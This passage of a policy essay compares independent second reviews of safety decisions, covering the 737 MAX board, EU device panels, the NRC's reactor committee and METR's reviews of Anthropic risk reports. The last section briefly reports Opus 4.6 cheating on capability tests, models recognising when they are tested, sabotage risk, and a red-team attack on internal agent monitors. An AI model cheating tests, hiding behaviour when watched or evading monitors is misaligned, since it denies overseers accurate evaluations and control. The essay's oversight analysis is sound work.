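The backup wheel that pilots turn by hand to move the stabilizer was a harder test of the board's independence. The Ethiopian Airlines first officer had apparently been unable to turn it. Boeing's figures showed that turning it could take more than 50 pounds of force, but the board could not check this because the engineering simulator did not reproduce the real forces. Members asked for an evaluation in a full flight simulator, then closed the matter after accepting flight-test data in a Boeing report, which was good evidence but came from the company under review.

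Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that during the recertification Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A second-tier review body would therefore be safer relying on tests that the company cannot influence.

The MAX board made Boeing's analysis more complete and the pilots' instructions clearer. But its work is weak evidence that such boards catch agency staff being too lenient with companies, because few FAA engineers would have wanted to be lenient about MCAS after 346 deaths.

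### Little to judge the later boards by

The 2020 law and the FAA's 2022 policy bring boards in near the start of a project, when they could catch a fault before anyone flies. It is too early to say whether they catch such faults. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* page, last updated in March 2025, mentions boards for the MAX and the 777X but gives no findings from the 777X board. No report from that board or audit of the boards as a group appears to be public.

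Reviews of related subjects are easier to find. Under the 2020 law, the FAA appointed 24 experts, including people from NASA, labor unions and airlines, to examine Boeing's safety culture. In 2024 they made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with them all. That October, the inspector general called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective", partly because the agency did not use data to decide what to audit (AIN's *DOT IG*, 2024). Neither review was meant to determine whether the FAA had accepted too little evidence for a particular design.

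The FAA has also tightened delegation. Since late 2021, FAA employees have had to approve every new member of the manufacturers' units that certify designs. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to investigate any interference with unit members and report the results. Congress later required yearly training for unit members, according to FAA testimony. These are sensible protections against pressure, but they don't protect against errors that designers and reviewers share.

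Outside advisers can also lose their positions when the government reorganizes its committees. In August 2025 the FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee lost its members in a government-wide effort to dissolve and reconstitute such committees. Congressional auditors warned in May 2026 that this could make the FAA miss a 2027 deadline for new standards on electric aircraft engines (AIN, 2026). The committee advises on rules and does not review individual aircraft. A board made up mostly of federal employees is less exposed to this kind of disruption.

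### Independence and access

The FAA picks a board's members. The MAX board sent its report to the executive director of the Aircraft Certification Service, who was also responsible for the office that oversaw Boeing. Other boards might well find it awkward to tell that official the service's engineers had been too lenient.

The FAA published the board's MAX report, but it only summarizes the board's opinion on whether pilots should pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, which regulators were debating. The board gave its full opinion to FAA management separately. If later boards report only to management, they will be a weaker deterrent than public critics.

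Because the board was inside the agency, its members could examine as much data as they needed. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences had less access. Congress had ordered the panel to review how the FAA estimates the risk of further crashes after a safety incident. The issue mattered because of a decision the agency made between the two MAX crashes.

In December 2018, according to The Columbian, the FAA calculated that without a fix the MCAS fault would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. The agency must at least issue an order about the danger when the figure is above 0.02 crashes. The FAA gave pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened three months after the calculation.

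FAA management declined to discuss this analysis with the panel. The panel could still criticize the general method, and it made 13 recommendations, including independent peer review for significant incidents. But without a right to see the records of the decision, it could not establish whether anyone had challenged the 2018 figures, or why the FAA had not grounded the fleet after a forecast of 15 crashes.

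The panel also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method, which makes peer review within the agency difficult. The calculations need that review because they depend on judgment more than their apparent precision suggests. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, once asked several agency pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a certain failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. A reviewer who saw only that figure would not know how much the pilots had disagreed.

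### Europe's expert panels for medical devices

European manufacturers cannot sell a heart valve or an artificial hip until an organization called a notified body has assessed it and issued a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), governments had designated 51 of these bodies under the EU's device regulation. Most are private companies. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees, much as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors.

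For the riskiest devices, the regulation adds a public second tier of expert panels, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates. The procedure works as follows:

1. The notified body assesses the manufacturer's clinical evidence and writes a report.
2. If the device is an implant in the highest risk class, or one of certain powered devices that put medicines into the body or remove them, the notified body sends its report to the panels.
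3. Screening experts decide whether the file needs a full opinion. They consider how novel the device is, whether it raises serious health concerns, and whether reports of serious incidents have increased.
4. If they want an opinion, a panel writes one within a legal limit of 60 days.
5. The notified body decides whether to issue the certificate. It can depart from the opinion but must justify this publicly.

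Notified bodies must submit every eligible file, but the EMA's *Key figures in 2024* and *Key figures in 2025* show that few of these files receive a full opinion.

| Year | Files screened | Opinions completed | Opinions per 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 33 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 | 24 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 | 8 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 277 | 31 | 11 |

The yearly rates are approximate because a panel may finish an opinion the year after screening. The EMA's text for 2025 also gives slightly different figures, with 115 files screened and 11 needing an opinion. On either count, about nine in ten files stopped at screening.

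The reasons for selection matter as much as the number. In August 2026 the EMA (2026) listed 16 opinions on devices that notified bodies were still assessing. The experts had chosen 15 of these devices for their novelty, one because of health concerns and none because of rising incidents. A notified body can also be too lenient with a familiar type of hip implant. Without random checks like those in Gujarat, it can be fairly confident that an ordinary implant will escape a full opinion.

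When panels do give an opinion, they often ask for more than the notified body accepted. Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reports that in most of the first ten published opinions, panels asked for more clinical data and another look at the risks. The EMA's *Highlights from the 3rd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025) summarizes a December 2025 meeting that used orthopedic implants as a case study. Studies of these implants often had incomplete long-term follow-up or did not properly measure how long an implant lasts, and these gaps frequently led panels and notified bodies to different conclusions. These disagreements show what the notified bodies had let through, which an agreement rate does not, but they do not show whether patients would have been harmed.

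Notified bodies at the meeting also said that when they are uncertain about a device, they often ask the manufacturer for stronger evidence to reduce the risk of a public disagreement with the panel. This looks like deterrence, which we would expect if notified bodies find it embarrassing to explain publicly why they departed from the panel's view. But they have an interest in appearing careful, so their account needs independent confirmation. A researcher could test it by comparing the evidence they demand for devices that only just fall under the procedure with the evidence they demand for devices that only just fall outside it.

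Under the procedure, panel members receive no feedback on whether anyone followed their advice. Notified bodies complained that some opinions were too vague to act on and that they had no way to ask what the experts meant. At an earlier meeting, described in the EMA's *Highlights from the 2nd Expert Panels and Notified Bodies workshop* (2025), participants wanted another round of clarification before an opinion became final, but the 60-day limit doesn't allow time for it.

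The public waits even longer, because the EMA publishes an opinion only after the notified body has finished its assessment. The oldest of the 16 unpublished opinions dated from November 2024, and 11 dated from 2025. Some manufacturers may be using the time to collect data that a panel asked for, which would be a good result. Others may have given up or be waiting for a slow assessment. Doctors cannot tell which, but the delay does them little harm while the device has no certificate.

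In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying device regulation, arguing that high costs and unpredictable reviews were driving useful products off the market. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, agrees that reform is necessary but opposes lowering safety standards or being less open about clinical evidence. Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' association, asked for more exchange with the panels.

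The European Parliament's public health committee has backed most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree to the changes.

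The Commission wants the panels to include a wider range of expertise and give more advice. The panels already advise some manufacturers on what clinical evidence to collect, and completed nine such procedures in 2025. If a panel has advised on a study, different experts should review the notified body's assessment of it. The same applies when an FDA committee is consulted early.

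## Who decides which cases are reviewed and who sits on the committee

Europe's screening experts choose which device files receive a full opinion. American committees have rarely had that choice. The ACRS has to review every new power reactor, while the FDA decides which drugs its committees review. In 2026 the NRC and Congress both moved to end much of the mandatory review of reactors, and members of Congress disagreed about who should choose the cases instead.

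Control over referrals is a large part of control over a committee. Most of the rest lies in appointing and removing its members.

### The ACRS's reach from 1957 to 2025

The 1957 law required the ACRS to review every application for a power reactor license. Since Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1962, the Act has required review of applications for construction permits and operating licenses, and has let the Commission decide which changes to existing permits and licenses to refer to the committee.

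A 1974 proposal would have let the Commission choose which applications the committee reviewed, and a 1975 proposal would have let the committee choose, but neither became law. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission again proposed letting the committee choose, but Congress again kept review compulsory.

The NRC's own regulations gave the committee work that the Act did not require. According to Gayed, this included reviewing renewals of reactor licenses and design certifications and, every three years, the agency's whole safety research program. Another regulation let the committee recommend new rules and gave the Commission 90 days to respond.

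Before 2025, reformers mostly proposed smaller changes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) wanted commissioners to engage more with the committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ACRS Reform Act* (2023), which did not pass, called for the NRC to collaborate more actively with the committee's chairman. A 2024 bill would have gone further by limiting the types of application the committee reviews and keeping the cost of its reviews out of the fees the NRC collects, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *H.R. 9199*.

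President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to revise its rules. Section 4(b) directed the NRC to reduce the functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy". The committee was applying the order to its own work by that November, according to the NRC's meeting notice, *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025).

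### The NRC's rule of November 2026

The NRC published its rule on the committee on November 17, 2026, six days before the order's deadline. Gayed describes four main changes:

- **Renewals.** The rule deletes the requirement to refer reactor license renewals, along with similar requirements for renewing other approvals, such as early site permits. The Commission may still ask for advice on an unusual case.
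- **Subject matter.** Committee reports must keep to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues in parts of the reactor that matter for safety. Physical security, routine radiation protection and emergency planning outside the plant are off limits.
- **Self-started work.** The committee can no longer begin a general study without the Commission's approval.
- **Factory-built reactors.** The committee reviews a design when the manufacturer applies for its license, and later applications to install copies do not reopen settled questions.

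The executive order's phrase was "novel *and* noteworthy". The rule uses "or" instead, so the committee can review a slightly wider range of cases. For example, a familiar valve that has begun to fail more often is noteworthy but not novel.

Reviewing a factory-built design only once makes sense if the review is thorough, but any fault the committee misses could appear in every copy. The NRC has no experience with this yet because nobody has applied under Part 53, its new licensing rules for advanced reactors.

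The agency expects 85 license renewals and estimates that dropping the committee's review will save 87.5 hours of work and $23,000 in travel on each. Ending the reviews of safety research would save 73,100 hours, roughly ten times as many as for all 85 renewals. Those hours are worth $16.1 million, or about $220 an hour. At that rate, dropping the renewal reviews would save about $3.6 million including travel, or $42,000 per renewal.

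The renewals, which Gayed presents as the rule's main benefit, save only an estimated 87.5 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. A company may wait longer than that for a place on the agenda of a committee that meets ten times a year, but the estimate is poor evidence that these reviews were a serious bottleneck.

The limit on work the committee starts on its own may matter more for safety. Its 1965 letter on pressure vessels and its 1966 letter on core melting, which it withheld, were both about reactors in general. The commissioners might well have refused if the committee had needed their approval to study core melting.

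Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported the rule, calling it "reflective of our mission" in the NRC announcement published by Newsroom America. His support is some evidence that the committee can work within the new limits, although the agency that wrote the rule also appoints the committee's members.

As of December 5, 2026, the rule is not in force. Comments close on December 17, and the rule takes effect on February 1, 2027 unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives significant adverse comments. It could well receive some. The NRC received only eleven comments on another rule issued in the same way, but judged some of them significant and adverse, including comments on aircraft-impact requirements (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026).

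In a September 2026 letter to NRC chairman Ho Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), some senators counted 27 rulemakings under the executive order and asked what part the ACRS had played in them.

### The bill in Congress

The NRC cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so its rule keeps compulsory review of new construction permits and operating licenses. In July 2026 Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill to end that requirement too. As introduced, the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow the committee to review an application only if the Commission "specifically requests" it. Members could propose a review or a study but would need the Commission's agreement to start one.

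Democrats on the energy subcommittee objected to this provision at a meeting on July 14. Kathy Castor of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported narrowing the committee's focus but said it had to be able to raise issues on its own initiative. The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote, and Harshbarger promised to work on the Democrats' concerns, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026).

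The House passed a revised version on November 9. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* says it gives the ACRS "new flexibility to decline" reviews that do not merit its attention. The House used a fast procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026) explains. The bill still needs Senate approval.

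In the 1970s, too, a proposal to let the Commission choose came first and one to let the committee choose came second.

| Year | Law or proposal | Who chooses the cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Review of every power reactor application | Nobody | Became law |
| 1962 | Changes to existing permits and licenses | The Commission | Became law |
| 1974 | New applications | The Commission | Not enacted |
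| 1975 | New applications | The committee | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Harshbarger's bill as introduced | The Commission | Replaced |
| November 2026 | Harshbarger's bill as the House passed it | The committee, which may decline | Needs Senate approval |
| November 2026 | NRC rule on renewals | The Commission | Due to take effect in February 2027 |

### Should the Commission choose?

Supporters of narrowing the committee's work argue that the NRC has built up its own technical expertise, so reviewing settled matters takes committee time away from new designs. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a fact sheet from Rep. Harshbarger's office, contrasts this with 1957, when nuclear power was largely untested and the government had few technical experts of its own. Harshbarger's statement introducing the bill, *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced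 Reactors* (2026), adds that every application would still get the NRC's full safety review.

The committee's limited time makes this a serious argument. Fifteen members working at most 130 days each have at most 1,950 working days a year. That allows an average of up to 65 days per report if they write 30 reports, but fewer than 20 if they write 100. Castor said that more than 100 companies are pursuing advanced reactors. Most will probably not apply soon, but a modest increase in applications would force the committee to give each case less time or make companies wait.

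Compulsory review of routine cases can also become a formality, like the second signature in some children's units.

The industry backs the change. But Maria Korsnick, who heads the Nuclear Energy Institute, told a June hearing on the package of bills that "a strong industry needs a strong regulator", according to Nuclear News' *Energy subcommittee discusses nuclear reform bills, draft legislation* (2026).

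The main objection is that commissioners don't review applications themselves, so they would have to ask the staff whether a case raised anything new. Staff who had done careful work might not mind a second review, but those who had given in to a company over weak evidence would have a strong reason to call the case routine. The committee would then be least likely to see the cases where its review would be most useful.

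Honest staff could also make the wrong choice, because they cannot refer a problem they haven't noticed. The third Dresden reactor was a copy of the second, so under a rule that favored reviewing novel designs, a Commission relying on the staff would probably not have sent it to the committee. The reactor might then have been built with weaker emergency cooling.

At the July meeting, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York cited two recent safety problems that she said the ACRS had identified independently, one with NuScale's cooling and the other with corrosion in Hermes 2. NuScale is the better-documented example, but its design was so new that almost any Commission would have referred it. Hermes 2 is more relevant to the bill because it uses the same reactor type as the first Hermes, so a Commission looking for novelty might have skipped it. However, the NRC staff finished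 their report two days after the committee's, so any change they made because of the corrosion problem must have been small or made earlier.

The supporters' point about expertise has also become weaker. Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey said more than 400 career staff had left the NRC since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit. If the first tier is losing experienced people, it is harder to argue that its work needs less checking.

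The Commission is also under pressure. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills* that the executive order set tight licensing deadlines, and that the administration has fired a Democratic commissioner and made the agency's decisions subject to White House review. A commissioner who might lose her job over a late license has less reason to send the application for another review.

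### Letting the committee decline

The version the House passed deals with the worst of these problems. The committee is not responsible for the staff's work, so it gains nothing by hiding a weak review. It can also skip the fourth reactor of the same design and spend the time on the first. Because staff cannot be sure which cases the committee will decline, they have a reason to prepare each one as if the committee will read it.

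But members might also decline the wrong cases. If the committee had been free to choose, it might have passed over the third Dresden reactor. Europe's device experts have a similar choice, and nearly all their opinions awaiting publication in August 2026 were on devices they had picked for novelty. An ACRS with the same freedom would probably also favor new technology over old equipment with a worsening record.

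The House bill tells the committee to focus on matters it has not acted on before. This saves time if the committee was right the first time, but it gives the committee less reason to look again if it missed something, as it did when it reviewed Three Mile Island.

Together, the bill and the rule would let the committee refuse work that the law now requires, but would make it get permission to start a general study that nobody had requested. A second-tier body needs the freedom to start work at least as much as the freedom to refuse it, because the most dangerous faults may be in plants that nobody has asked it to examine.

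A random sample would cover some of what both the Commission and the committee overlook. If the ACRS reviewed one in five of the 85 renewals, chosen by lot, it would review 17, at a cost of about $700,000 over several years by the NRC's estimates. Staff would not know which renewals the committee would read, and researchers could compare the results with those the Commission chose to refer. The back-checks in Gujarat also covered one in five readings.

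### How the FDA has used its discretion

The FDA already has the kind of choice for drugs that the NRC commissioners would get. Its referrals fell steeply despite a rule that it must refer new active ingredients or explain why it did not. The rule has done little to encourage meetings, probably because the FDA gives its explanation in the letter announcing its decision, when it is too late to hold a meeting.

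Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in spring 2025, also had doubts about the committees, as Tidmarsh did. He preferred one-day panels of experts whom the agency picked for a particular subject. That year the panels discussed talc, infant formula, hormone therapy for menopause and antidepressant use in pregnancy. They did not vote, and the FDA did not run them as formal advisory committees.

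Most members of the panel on antidepressants were critical of the drugs, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists complained that the panel was badly unbalanced. The panel on hormone therapy met in July, and in November the FDA announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from those products. Makary said he had not called a formal committee because such meetings were slow, bureaucratic, expensive and often conflicted.

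He had a point about speed, and many gynecologists had wanted the hormone warnings changed, so the panel may have given good advice. But if an agency picks experts whose opinions it already knows, it learns little from hearing them agree. The formal committees have standing members, published questions and usually a vote. These make it harder for the agency to get the answer it wants, but they are also a large part of why the meetings are slow.

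The FDA is only partly comparable to the NRC, because it approves around 50 new drugs a year and has long experience with most types, while the NRC approves a handful of reactors. Still, the FDA's record suggests that an agency free to choose which cases are reviewed will hold far fewer reviews, even if nobody tells it to.

### Appointment, conflicts of interest and removal

An agency that must submit cases to a committee may still be able to choose the committee's members. The NRC commissioners appoint everyone on the ACRS, and the FDA can also add temporary members after it knows which drug they will judge.

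Expertise is the first thing to look for in a member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) listed the committee's fields as reactor operations, risk assessment, accident analysis, plant design, materials science and several kinds of engineering. These suit most reactor problems. Psychology is not on the list, even though the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of the 737 MAX both reacted in ways that designers had not expected. Harshbarger's original bill called for a "diverse background of technical expertise", which was one of its better ideas because members with different training are less likely to share the staff's mistakes.

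The same bill would have limited new members to two four-year terms and let the Commission name the chair, whom members now elect. Term limits can make members more independent, because members in their last term cannot be reappointed. But the bill allowed more terms if the Commission found a "compelling need", which would have given members a reason to avoid displeasing it. A chair appointed by the Commission might also hesitate to put an awkward subject on the agenda.

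Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about a reactor or a drug have often worked for its maker. Federal law bars part-time advisers from matters that affect their finances unless the agency grants a waiver. In April 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit the role of company employees on its committees where the law allowed. That limit could have little effect on drug votes, because industry representatives on those committees already could not vote.

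Moffitt linked committee members' conflicts of interest to later safety problems, while Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found no effect on how often the FDA and its committees disagreed. Moffitt's result is more relevant to safety, because a committee with conflicts could agree with a lenient agency on a bad decision.

Officials can also cite conflicts of interest as a reason to remove committee members. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp. He also said the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 without the dismissals. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them well-known critics of vaccines or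 vaccine policy. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot for every newborn.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, when he rebuilt the committee. The judge suspended most of the new appointments and the votes the new members had taken, but did not reinstate the 17.

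The vaccine committee does not check staff reviews as the ACRS does, but the same law covers both. The ruling suggests that the law protects a committee's balance better than it protects individual members. It came nine months after the dismissals, and by then the new members had changed national advice. In that time, a regulator that replaced a troublesome committee could issue several licenses.

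ACRS members might be just as easy to remove. The Atomic Energy Act gives them four-year terms but does not require the Commission to have a reason for dismissing them, and courts have often treated a fixed term as a limit on service that does not protect against earlier dismissal. The commissioners themselves became less secure when the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, allowed the president to remove the heads of independent agencies. Daily Energy Insider reported that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, warned that his party's support for nuclear bills would "evaporate" if the administration fired or threatened another commissioner.

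Congress could require the Commission to have a good reason for dismissing an ACRS member. *Slaughter* may not rule this out, because it concerned officials who run agencies, while the committee's members only give advice. Staggered terms would also help, since commissioners who waited for terms to expire would need several years to replace a majority. Neither protection would help much if the Commission could stop sending cases to the committee.

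## Second looks at AI reviewers that already exist

Laws and regulations require a second group of experts to review at least some reactors, medical devices and aircraft. In frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the developer usually decides whether anyone checks the people who judged its model safe. The nearest equivalent to an ACRS letter is probably a set of reviews in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examines risk reports by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

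### Who reviews frontier AI first

A developer's own safety staff usually judge a new model first. They know more about it than any outsider, but the developer pays them, as Boeing paid the employees who certified its designs for the FAA.

Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department. Both have tested models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which lets it demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself.

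Private evaluators depend on developers for access but differ on whether to accept payment from them. Donations fund most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a large amount of free computing from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it wants evaluators to be paid fairly. Payment would let more evaluators stay in business, but it would also give them a reason to please the developers paying them.

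| First-tier reviewer | Who pays | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety teams | The developer | Models, training details and internal records | What the developer approves |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Models, mainly by voluntary agreement | Its own findings, without developers' confidential information |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American taxpayers | Models, mainly by voluntary agreement | Its own findings, without developers' confidential information |
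| EU AI Office | The EU budget | Documents and models, by legal demand if necessary | Findings, without trade secrets |
| METR | Mostly donors | Whatever each developer agrees to | Reports, often after the developer has checked them for confidential information |
| Apollo Research | It favors payment for evaluations | Whatever each developer agrees to | Findings, within its agreements with developers |

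METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model tests, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. An evaluator needs the company's permission to test a closed model before its release.

Most of these evaluators examine the model rather than the developer's conclusion about it, but the two can overlap. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". METR had to trust OpenAI's answers, but according to its *Progress Report* (2025), they made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR left details of the checklist out of its public report, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to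 OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR said these omissions did not affect its conclusions, but readers had to trust METR about that.

In October 2025, METR took on a different job, reviewing Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage (METR, 2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold, then published METR's review alongside one by its own staff, as it announced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. This was a second look in the full sense because METR judged whether the first-tier reviewers had shown what they claimed.

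### A review of a survey of 16 employees

A later review is the best documented. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable public model. One section addressed the danger that AI might automate scientific research, including AI research, and so speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low.

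Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic shared. On March 6, a small METR team received an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and also drew on material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

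METR found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent, but only the second group would have given much support to a claim of very low risk.

Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR learned by asking that one of the five had never answered the question directly.

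METR had other complaints about the survey. Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, which could push the results in one direction. It had written at the start that the survey would help rule the danger in or out, and had described the capabilities in the key table as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, because software developers in its own experiments had been poor judges of how much AI helped them.

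Two more objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had treated research on AI as an early warning for automation in other sciences without arguing for this in any detail. It had also considered only full automation, but progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

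This is a clear example of a second-tier reviewer finding that the first tier had accepted too little evidence. However, the months of public use were available as evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence, and no reviewer would ever have it for a model that a company uses only internally. METR's tests were a better substitute, but METR could not give an independent opinion on them.

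### What changed after the reviews

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two finished versions of the review. In one it judged the report as it stood, and in the other it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

METR expected Anthropic to say that one employee had not answered directly, and to describe the improvements in the survey question as "modest". Because of these corrections, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one. Four significant issues and three minor ones remained, all about the strength of the reasoning. A company can reword a sentence far more easily than it can run a better survey, which takes time and may produce an unwelcome answer.

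Anthropic made more changes after an earlier review of its separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would reliably catch bad behavior, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. It also objected to Anthropic's use of a small employee survey to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities.

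| | Sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| METR began its official review | February 11, 2026 | March 6, 2026 |
| METR shared a draft review | February 25 | April 14 |
| METR sent final versions to Anthropic | March 4 | April 27 |
| METR published | March 12 | May 8 |
| Issues dropped because of changes by Anthropic | Two significant and six minor, plus one already settled privately | One significant and one minor |
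| Changes Anthropic's publication check led to in METR's text | One minor issue reworded | None |

For the sabotage report, the removed issues included requests for clearer claims about the capabilities a model would need to cause harm. Some of METR's remaining doubts came from its own capability tests, where it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model. It had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

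When METR asked questions privately, Anthropic made two useful admissions that were not in the public version of the report. Anthropic had used AI to scan its training tasks for anything that rewarded seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4 percent of them. Staff had then checked those tasks by hand, so METR lowered its concern. Anthropic also said that one published experiment had problems with its method and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete a hidden task. That made METR a little less worried about the result but a little more worried about undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

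Anthropic had withheld five passages from the public, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. But it noted that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have released part of another passage with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the many facts that Anthropic had disclosed only in private messages.

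The arrangement also let Anthropic remove sensitive information from METR's reviews and veto their publication. METR wants to end the general veto. In the meantime, it had permission to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so if Anthropic had blocked a review, people would at least have known that the review existed, though not what METR had found.

Secrecy also limits checking within METR. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a code name. This makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can notice a mistake.

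METR has tried other kinds of second look. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. This was close to a back-check, because METR tested the safeguards directly and did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. METR also lists recommendations it made on how OpenAI assessed the risks of its gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

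### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

In its early work with companies, METR piloted some tests before release but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Anthropic has since written outside review into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks.

The version that took effect in July 2026 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge whether they agree with it. A "highly capable" model is one that has passed Anthropic's threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research.

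The second condition makes some sense, since outsiders can criticize a complete report themselves. But the METR reviews show why publication may not be enough. Readers of the research section had Anthropic's summary of the survey, but METR needed private access to see what was wrong with that summary.

If a review does take place, Anthropic promises terms that are better than METR had:

- Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require.
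- Neither the reviewing organization nor the people conducting the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff.
- Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.
- Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

The deadline looks tight, given that METR's work on a single section of the February report took 52 days from first materials to final versions. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, which would save time but make it harder for any of them to notice a problem that spans sections.

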